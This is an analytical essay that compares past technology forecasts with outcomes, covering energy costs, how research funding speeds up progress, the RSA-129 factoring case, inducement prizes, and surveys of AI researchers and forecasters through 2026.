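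Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. This fits the idea that forecasters leave out future effort. It also means that anyone who relied on the historical record alone would have made the same kind of error, so the specialists were not missing something obvious in it. The researchers warn against generalising. They looked no more than ten years ahead, and their six technologies depended on many of the same policies, so the six errors in one direction are not independent evidence.

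Failed technologies also tend to drop out of such a comparison, because scoring a cost forecast requires an actual cost, and a technology that hardly anyone builds doesn't have a reliable one. Cellulosic ethanol, for example, was well funded but disappointed so badly that there is little to measure.

Later work on wind power and batteries found the same kind of error. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016), Wiser, Jenni and colleagues reported the views of 163 leading specialists, but within five years costs had fallen far faster than the specialists expected. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the new panel's cost forecasts for 2050 were half the earlier panel's.

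*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. A curve through the forecasts has battery prices reaching about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but battery packs reached that price in 2024. The forecasts varied widely, so many individual experts must have been closer than the curve.

Energy surveys are also unusual because some take account of funding. The interviewer asks what a technology will cost if governments spend a certain amount on research, then asks again with a larger amount. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) analysed surveys of this type in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*. When told to assume more research money, experts lowered their cost estimates by an amount that varied between technologies, but their confidence did not change.

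*Water electrolysis* describes a smaller survey, in which Schmidt and colleagues asked ten specialists about the equipment for making hydrogen. The specialists thought more research funding could cut the equipment's capital cost by 7–24% by 2030, and larger-scale production could cut it by a further 22–29%.

Specialists therefore take funding into account when an interviewer mentions it, but these surveys can't show whether they allow enough for it. Spending on each technology follows only one path, so nobody can observe what the technology would have cost under the others.

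It may also help to ask experts about a technology's characteristics rather than its cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, then used past data to turn these ratings into a rate of cost reduction. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the range it projected overlapped with actual costs. Experts seem to find it hard to convert much of what they know about a technology into a price or a date.

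### Abrupt advances

Extending a past trend gives poor forecasts when an abrupt advance breaks the trend. One group of researchers compiled a spreadsheet of abrupt technological advances and estimated how many years each would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The record for the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose from 35 to 93 kelvin in 1987, an increase that would have taken about 140 years at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme of the modern advances that clearly broke an established trend. They raised the power of the best explosive from less than twice that of the same weight of TNT to about 4,500 times, equivalent to some 6,800 years of progress at the earlier rate.

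The spreadsheet contains 88 jumps of at least ten years, but they come from only about 63 events, because the compilers entered some events under several measures. For example, the oldest Egyptian pyramid appears three times. In many cases the earlier data are too sparse to show the trend clearly. Only 15 events clearly depart from an established trend, ten of them by a century or more.

The compilers also included columns for how much effort people were putting into each measure, whether a surge of effort caused the jump, and whether anyone had anticipated it. This is nearly what is needed to test the comparative claim. But they scored effort for only a small part of the list, mostly records for crossing the Atlantic, and the scores are guesses on a scale of 1 to 5. They often left the anticipation column blank or entered a question mark. Where they did give an answer, it is their own opinion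 or that of the person who suggested the case, not a dated forecast by an expert.

Even with every cell filled in, the spreadsheet would list only jumps. It omits problems that received a great deal of effort without progress, so it can't be used to estimate how often effort leads to a jump. Experts can also predict a jump correctly. The atomic bomb was one of the largest in the spreadsheet, yet the scientists working on it predicted its date fairly well, using what they knew about fission rather than the history of explosives. The spreadsheet is most useful as a list of cases in which inside knowledge would have helped forecasters more than a trend line.

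### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of the faults Muehlhauser complained of. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast dangers facing humanity. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters. The organisers fixed the questions in advance and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

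The participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and specialists with other specialists. Finally, the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated again and gave new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the results for technology from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Each percentage is the probability that a group had given to what happened. The three tests below the Olympiad are benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

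| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
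| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both the specialists and the superforecasters expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology. Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost about twice what the specialists predicted. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured one-sixtieth as much as the specialists expected and about one-thirtieth as much as the superforecasters expected.

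AI was famous and very well funded in 2022, and so, by the standards of their fields, were hydrogen and air capture. In 2021 the US Congress set aside $8 billion for regional hydrogen projects and $3.5 billion for air-capture projects. Predicting faster progress in all three because they were famous and well funded would have improved the AI forecasts but made the hydrogen and air-capture forecasts even worse. This is strong evidence against routinely adjusting forecasts for fame and funding, although it comes from only a few technologies.

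Part of the explanation may be that money takes effect sooner in some fields than in others. An AI company can rent more computing power within weeks, while a factory that captures carbon dioxide takes years to plan and build. Congress's money could hardly have produced much by 2024, and forecasters may have reacted to the announcements without allowing for construction time. The tournament's results can't confirm this because they don't show why forecasters chose their numbers.

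The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, which happened to advance quickly, but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the questions the institute has scored, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the AI results don't show that specialists are better forecasters.

Forecasts about hydrogen also show how quickly errors can change direction. Meng and colleagues found that forecasts for 2019 were too pessimistic for five technologies out of six. Two of the six were electrolysis cells, so forecasters must have been too pessimistic about at least one of them. Five years later, the tournament's participants were far too optimistic about the price of the hydrogen that such cells produce. The two sets of forecasts covered different quantities, since the price of hydrogen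 also depends on the price of electricity and how much of the time the equipment runs. Still, anyone who had concluded from the 2019 results that experts are too pessimistic about this technology would have adjusted the later forecasts in the wrong direction.

The AI results look somewhat stronger than they are, for two reasons. First, all four surprises have a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Second, forecasters had to predict the year AI would win the Olympiad, and that question could enter the results by mid-2025 only because AI had already won. Other questions about dates, including when advanced AI will first exist, are missing from the results because the events have not happened yet. The questions about hydrogen and air capture had a fixed year, 2024, so they would have had an answer whatever happened.

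The institute also scored the tournament's participants against members of the public and two simple rules, a comparison that older collections lack. One rule predicts no change, and the other extends the recent trend. Both specialists and superforecasters easily beat the public. The typical participant was 1.82 standard deviations more accurate, which would put a member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. But as individuals, the participants did not beat either rule.

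Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians were better than predicting no change, and no evidence that they were better than extending the trend. The institute explains that a simple rule could easily answer many of the questions. Some were about unlikely events that did not occur, and others were about quantities that change slowly. The rules' good average accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted the gold medal.

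Even so, forecasts based on trends were more accurate than individual judgment in both the Tauri Group's collections and the energy study, though the two used quite different questions and methods. If spending on a problem has been growing for years, the trend already includes its effect. Only a change in how fast spending grows, or in what the money can buy, would justify forecasting an earlier date than the trend implies.

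The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100, so the accuracy results don't show whose long-range forecasts to rely on. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. It includes new figures for hydrogen and air capture, and a question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

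## How much do money and attention speed up research?

Energy specialists lower their cost estimates when an interviewer tells them to assume a larger research budget. Whether they lower their estimates enough depends on how much money speeds up research. A convenient measure is the effort elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when effort (people, money and equipment) rises by one per cent.

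### A simple model

The simplest assumption is that speed is proportional to effort raised to a power:

speed = *k* × *E*^*ε*

Here *E* is the effort, *ε* is the effort elasticity, and *k* reflects how easy the problem is with current methods. If effort becomes *m* times as large, research goes *m*^*ε* times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, ten teams make progress ten times as fast as one. The elasticity is probably lower for most problems, because teams duplicate one another's work and funders back the most promising approaches first. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the effort gives about 3.2 times the speed, so a problem that would have taken 30 years takes about 9.5 years.

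Money can't shorten every step. The COVID-19 vaccine trials, for example, had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. If 5 of the 30 years are spent waiting like this, money shortens only the other 25, to about 8, for a total of about 13 years.

| Effort elasticity | Speed with ten times the effort | New length of a 30-year problem | New length if 5 years are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 16.9 years | 19.1 years |
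| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 9.5 years | 12.9 years |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 5.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.0 years | 7.5 years |

These effects are large, but they make experts too pessimistic only if the experts miss part of the rise in effort or underestimate what it will achieve. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and no step has a fixed length. A forecaster who foresees the tenfold rise and knows the elasticity correctly predicts 9.5 years. One who expects effort to stay the same predicts 30 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.32. One who expects effort to triple predicts 17 years, for a ratio of 0.55. One who foresees the whole rise but wrongly assumes an elasticity of 1 is too optimistic, predicting 3 years for a ratio of 3.2.

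Budgets usually grow gradually, which makes the rise easier to miss. Suppose effort grows by 20% a year and the elasticity of research speed with respect to effort is 0.5. A problem that would take 30 years at constant effort then takes about 14.5 years, and effort has grown to 14 times its original level by the end. A forecast that assumed constant effort would be wrong by a factor of two.

### Parallel attempts

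Funders often use extra money to try several approaches at once. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Ten more add only 23 percentage points, bringing the chance to 88%. This is one reason to expect an elasticity below 1.

A set of approaches is much less likely to produce a success if they all share an obstacle. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some unknown difficulty defeats all ten approaches, and that each has an even chance of working if the difficulty doesn't exist. Each approach has a 10% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%. Funding a hundred would barely raise it. HIV vaccine developers seem to have faced a shared obstacle like this. When TsviBT and Demski disagree about whether AI companies can find a missing idea by trying many things, they are partly disagreeing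 about how much the attempts have in common.

### The 40-quadrillion-year estimate

In cryptography, a forecast that assumed constant effort turned out to be badly wrong. The RSA encryption system, introduced in 1977, relies on the difficulty of reversing a multiplication: computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the product is very hard. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American included a message that RSA's inventors had encrypted with a 129-digit number, later known as RSA-129. They offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it.

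Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number of the kind it uses would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best method then known. Less than 17 years later, in April 1994, a team with about 600 volunteers factored a 129-digit one. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff et al.) describes how they did it.

They used the quadratic sieve, which looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, dividing 10² by 91 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3². So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a 129-digit number the search is enormous, but it splits easily into separate jobs. The volunteers ran it on more than 1,600 machines for about 220 days, mostly when the machines were otherwise idle. A parallel supercomputer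 then spent 45 hours combining the results.

Nearly all of Rivest's error came from assuming that factoring methods would stay the same. He had not underestimated hardware, since he assumed a machine that could do a billion of the necessary multiplications per second, which Atkins and colleagues still thought barely feasible in 1994. They calculated that with a newer algorithm, this machine would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 in two months, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated. They suspect that he also miscounted the zeros and should have written 4 quadrillion years, though he could not remember how he got the figure.

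The inventors turned the estimate, which gave no date, into a forecast when they felt confident enough to write that the message would "never be recovered". In 1976 the mathematician Richard Guy had written that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers of no special form before the end of the century. By 1994 researchers had factored numbers of 116, 120 and 129 digits.

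Money explains little of why RSA-129 was factored sooner than predicted. The prize was $100, and volunteers supplied most of the computing. Fame probably helped more, because hundreds of people donated spare computer time to a challenge that many had read about. RSA encryption may also have drawn mathematicians to factoring, but nobody has measured how much later the new algorithms would have come without it. RSA-129 is good evidence that forecasters go wrong when they assume methods won't improve, but it tells us little about the effect of funding.

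Forecasts that assume methods won't change work well over short periods. Researchers had used the factorization of a 116-digit number to predict that a 120-digit one would take 950 mips years, and it took about 825. (A mips year is the work a computer running a million instructions per second does in a year.) The same kind of calculation gave 4,200 mips years for RSA-129, and the team that factored it estimated that the work had taken 4,000 to 6,000. The team calculated that its program would need at least 500,000 mips years for the 155-digit numbers then in common use, but it knew a better algorithm was coming and advised against any firm prediction.

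RSA's inventors were badly wrong about one number, but the kind of problem they relied on is still hard, and RSA has survived because its users switched to longer numbers. Factoring a 250-digit challenge number took several months and tens of thousands of computers in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. Eric Lu, an engineer, published a factor of a 260-digit one in September 2026. The numbers that protect real messages are more than twice as long, and according to the article, ordinary computers probably won't be able to factor them unless someone finds a much better method.

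### Money follows problems that look solvable

The effort elasticity (how much extra effort speeds up research) is hard to measure because funders choose what to fund. Suppose ten problems are 5 years from a solution, ten others are 40 years away, and a funder who can tell them apart pays only for the first ten. Even if the money has no effect, researchers will solve the funded problems eight times as fast as the others. Comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that funding sped up the research, because of reverse causation, in which problems attract money when they are close to being solved.

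Suppose funders choose problems that are 5 years from being solved over problems that are 40 years away. Experts who see the same signs as the funders will predict both times correctly. This reverse causation can make money look effective when it isn't, but it makes experts look pessimistic only if funders know something the experts don't. When governments instead fund problems that cheaper efforts have failed to solve, money looks less useful than it is.

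Economists try to isolate the effect of funding or demand by finding changes in them that have nothing to do with how solvable a problem is. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boom generation. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how much each potential market grew or shrank as the population aged. Scientific discoveries in the 1980s could not have caused the earlier baby boom, so any link between these market changes and new drugs should reflect demand.

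Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to 4–6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. Potential market is a calculated quantity, and a 1% rise in it went with a rise of about 4% in actual sales, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales, an elasticity of about 1. They also concluded that companies respond to population changes 10–20 years ahead. If companies can anticipate a market that early, experts on the industry should be able to foresee much of the research effort too.

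Later work found a weaker response. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used global sales, because American buyers account for only about 40% of demand. Successful drugs create their own sales, so the researchers isolated the part of market growth that came from national income and from the number of people dying of each group of diseases. When a market grew by 10%, the number of new drugs for it rose by about 2.5%, while most earlier studies had put the rise nearer 5%. The researchers suggest that the response might be so weak because more drugs mean more competition and lower profits, and because companies may already have used the best ideas.

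These figures all relate new drugs to sales, so they aren't effort elasticities. To convert them, we need to know how much research spending rises with sales. A study that Dubois and colleagues cite gives a rough idea, finding that a 1% rise in drug prices led to 0.58% more research spending. If research spending responds to sales as it does to prices, an elasticity of 0.25 to sales means an effort elasticity of 0.25 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.4. This estimate combines results from different data and shouldn't be taken very seriously, but it suggests that 0.5 isn't an absurd value for the examples above.

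The response could be much weaker for a particular unsolved problem. A company that wants to sell more heart drugs can develop whichever new one looks easiest, and that drug may count as a success even if ten similar ones exist. A company that wants to make the first drug for an untreatable disease can't switch to an easier target.

### Public grants and borderline applications

Azoulay and colleagues found a different source of near-random variation in funding, which comes from the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of medical research. Committees of scientists, each covering one field, score grant applications. Separate institutes, each responsible for a group of diseases, then fund applications in order of rank until the money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good. In any year, some areas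 of research happen to have more of their borderline applications above the cut-off than expected, so they get extra money that has little to do with their prospects.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced the effect of these windfalls on patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two to three grants. The count included patents on related subjects that did not cite NIH research, so the figure allows for public research replacing some private research.

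This is some of the best evidence that money causes progress rather than merely following it, though a patent is still far from a cure. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address. Someone who predicts progress on a disease from its own budget will therefore overestimate the budget's effect on that disease and miss the contribution of research on other diseases.

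### Turning money into effort

A research budget can double in a year, which is faster than the number of people able to do the research can grow. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) studied NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. It compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

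Myers also estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, on a measure of how much a new project differs from their past work. He based this on their decisions about which competitions to enter. None of the NIH's common grants is that large. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) uses his data to show that the amount on offer mattered much less than how closely the topic matched what a scientist already did. However, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of the research, reports that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost of switching.

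Fame might be a cheaper way to recruit people who have not yet specialised, such as students choosing a field. But these recruits need years of training, so even a very famous problem probably gains experienced researchers slowly.

A sudden increase in funding can also raise prices more than output. The NIH budget doubled over five years around the turn of the century. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that biomedical publications from American laboratories kept rising steadily after 1999 but did not accelerate rapidly. The article argues that a gradual increase might have achieved more, because labs need time to add people and equipment, and both become more expensive when everyone wants them at once. It notes that this is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what slower growth would have produced.

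Generous grants may reduce the pressure to hurry. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how each would change their research. Larger and longer grants made them less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is competition for funding. Academics might respond differently to real grants, but the result is a reason to distinguish money that a field competes for from money that its researchers already have.

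The Second World War is the usual example of money and urgency working together. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for work on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other problems. It also reduced duplication in the malaria programme by dividing thousands of compounds among research groups so that together they covered all the candidates. In the model, this kind of coordination raises the elasticity, because ten groups studying different compounds achieve more than ten groups that might pick the same ones.

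Gross and Sampat argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that several features of this system are still useful, especially in a crisis, but they warn against generalising too far from the war. Reverse causation is one reason for caution, because an agency that needed results before the war ended had a strong incentive to choose problems that looked solvable within a few years.

### More researchers for the same rate of progress

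Adding researchers doesn't always speed up a field. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

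Research productivity in semiconductors therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an earlier version of the paper. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort each decade to maintain the same percentage growth.

The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends on how one measures progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, argues that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip has more than 30 million times as many components in the same area. The next doubling adds far more components than the first did, so it would be strange if it took no more people.

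A forecaster needs to know why each researcher achieved less. The elasticity may be low, meaning that additional researchers mostly duplicate work or pursue worse ideas, in which case a sudden increase in effort will achieve little. Or *k* may have fallen because the field had already made the easier improvements. A sudden increase could then still help a great deal, although the field would need further increases to keep progressing. Moore's Law is consistent with either explanation, or with a mixture.

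Moore's Law is also a clear example of a trend that already includes rising effort. Anyone who extended it in 1975 was assuming that research effort would keep growing, even if they never thought about research budgets, because the prediction could come true only if the industry kept adding researchers.

### Prizes

Inducement prizes are a simple way to attract both money and attention to a problem. A sponsor announces a goal and pays whoever reaches it first, so competitors bear the cost of failure. AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) is a small, unfinished data set compiled in 10–12 hours. It covers 18 goals, not counting a group of Daily Mail aviation prizes with mixed results. By 2022, sponsors had paid for seven of the 18, and eleven were still open. The data set doesn't record when experts expected anyone to win, so it can't show whether prizes bring solutions sooner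 than predicted. It also doesn't include similar problems without a prize for comparison.

The waits varied widely. Charles Lindbergh won the Orteig Prize for flying non-stop between New York and Paris 8 years after it was announced, and Paul MacCready won the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight after 18. In 1714 the British government offered a prize, worth $5.7 million in 2022 money, for a way to find longitude at sea. Navigators can work out their longitude by comparing local noon with a clock that keeps their home port's time. The data set lists this contest as ending in 1735, when John Harrison finished his first sea clock. But he spent decades on better ones and received his last payment in 1773, so a fairer figure for the wait is between 21 and 59 years.

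The American defence research agency DARPA got results much faster with its Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the desert. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's team won. The goal was easy to check, the teams could test their vehicles in advance, and everyone could see what had gone wrong in the first race. But a desert course without pedestrians or ordinary traffic was a much easier problem than a city, and the public couldn't ride in a driverless taxi until 15 years later.

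DARPA set a goal that looked achievable, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute chose problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer. In 2000 the institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, before AI began to solve others in 2026. Grigori Perelman, who proved the conjecture, refused the million dollars, so money probably wasn't why he worked on it.

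## How have forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened?

The first famous forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, made theirs in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a November 1957 lecture. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so the first forecast took about four times as long as predicted to come true. Whether and when the second came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that few people outside the specialty had heard of.

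Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. AI still can't do all human work, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 3 for Simon's forecast and already about 2 for Minsky's, even if a generation means 30 years.

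AI was a small field in the 1960s, with a handful of laboratories funded mostly by the US military. Japan's Fifth Generation project tests the claim about well-funded problems better, because it was both famous and expensive. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 as a ten-year programme, and the government spent more than $400 million on it. The goal was to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. Its engineers relied on logic programming, in which people write facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They built machines with many processors to do this quickly.

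By 1992 Japan's machines worked, but nobody could hold a conversation with one, and cheap ordinary computers had become fast enough to run the same kind of software. Most people first had a fluent conversation with a computer in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had learned from vast amounts of text instead of following written rules. The planners' aims were more targets than forecasts, so calculating a ratio from them would be unfair. Japan spent ten years funding a method that could not reach the goal, and more money for it would probably not have helped.

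### Surveys of AI researchers

People who make bold predictions in public may not think like the rest of their field. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, emailed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 352 of them answered. She asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel.

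In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander judged which of these milestones AI had reached. Six had come early and six were late, which is about what one would expect if the median forecasts were unbiased. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

The even score is misleading, though. The researchers had predicted all six of the early milestones for 2026, so a count made in 2023 could include them only if they came early. Of the eleven milestones predicted for 2023 or before, AI reached two in the predicted year and none sooner. It reached the other nine late or had not yet reached them, including folding laundry, predicted for 2021, and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, predicted for 2020. The researchers were somewhat too optimistic about these eleven milestones.

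Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new people. When Alexander scored it the next year, nine milestones had come earlier than predicted. None could have come later, because the panel's earliest predicted date for any milestone was 2024. But this censoring can't explain the size of the errors, because the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so soon. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years, so the ratios of actual to predicted time were about 0.03 to 0.06.

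Some of the answers were not really forecasts, because Grace had kept a few milestones that AI had already reached so that the two surveys would match. For example, the researchers predicted that AI would win at top-level poker in 2027, although a program had beaten champions in 2019. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

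Alexander suspects that many people answer such questions by naming a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years, the same habit gives a good forecast in 2016 and a terrible one in 2022. The data only partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the shift expected if researchers had always named the same wait.

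The answers about mathematics changed in the other direction. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. AI had done it by 2026, so the ratios of actual to predicted time are 0.2 and 0.27. The later panel's error was smaller in years, 11 instead of 40, but nearly as large in proportion to the time it predicted.

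Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date was 2061 in the first survey in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years passed between the first and last surveys, and the other 19 come from the median date moving earlier. Forecasts had not always moved in that direction. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, questioned some of Grace's 2016 respondents again, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

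Nobody can check these dates yet, and they depend heavily on how the question is framed. Grace asked some of the researchers when machines could do every occupation, which should mean nearly the same thing as every task. In 2016 their median answer was 2138, 77 years later than the answer about tasks. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats such framing effects as a general weakness of expert surveys. People at the leading AI companies see new results first, but Portfolio says the 2024 sample probably includes too few of them because those companies publish less than they used to.

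### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest survey avoids some of these problems. Its 421 participants forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, so their questions had answers whether progress was fast or slow. The participants were mostly junior and expected advanced AI early. The table is based on Epoch AI's account. The figures in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI had only just announced.

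| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, with 1 as the human benchmark | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
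| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-Bench. Some participants forecast high SWE-Bench scores because AI companies work specifically to raise them and often put that result first when they announce a model. Scores rose by less than these participants expected. On Cybench, some participants wrongly predicted that companies would avoid reporting high scores that might alarm regulators.

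The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The survey gave participants an out-of-date starting figure, and a better one would have been about $6.4 billion. But many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which even from $6.4 billion gives at most $19.2 billion, and it grew 4.8 times. These participants were more enthusiastic about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also overestimated public worry. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

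### Who did best between 2025 and 2026?

The most useful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute regularly surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds.

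The panel's median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The public expected 27%, 38% and 50%. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore reached 75% in little more than a year, while experts had expected it to take five and a half years. The ratio of actual to predicted time was at most about 0.2.

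The AI Digest group had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right, while LEAP's experts forecast 31% half a year later. But the AI Digest group had seen o3's score of 24%, whereas LEAP's organisers told their panel that the best score so far was 19%, because Epoch AI's own tests gave lower results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the AI Digest group is better at forecasting in general.

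Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts over 18 months. Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did better but were still too slow, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the company heads' predictions for the next six months and allowed six to eighteen months instead would have done well.

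Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, also scored their own forecasts. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists but still predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Todd predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the same date, but AI had reached 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have been too optimistic on this question, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies.

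Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The median panellist thought AI would assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a smaller error than those on benchmarks. The large misses all have the same main cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether this would last. Todd often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The errors are therefore not independent failures of judgment, and the same people could have looked too optimistic if those eighteen months had gone differently.

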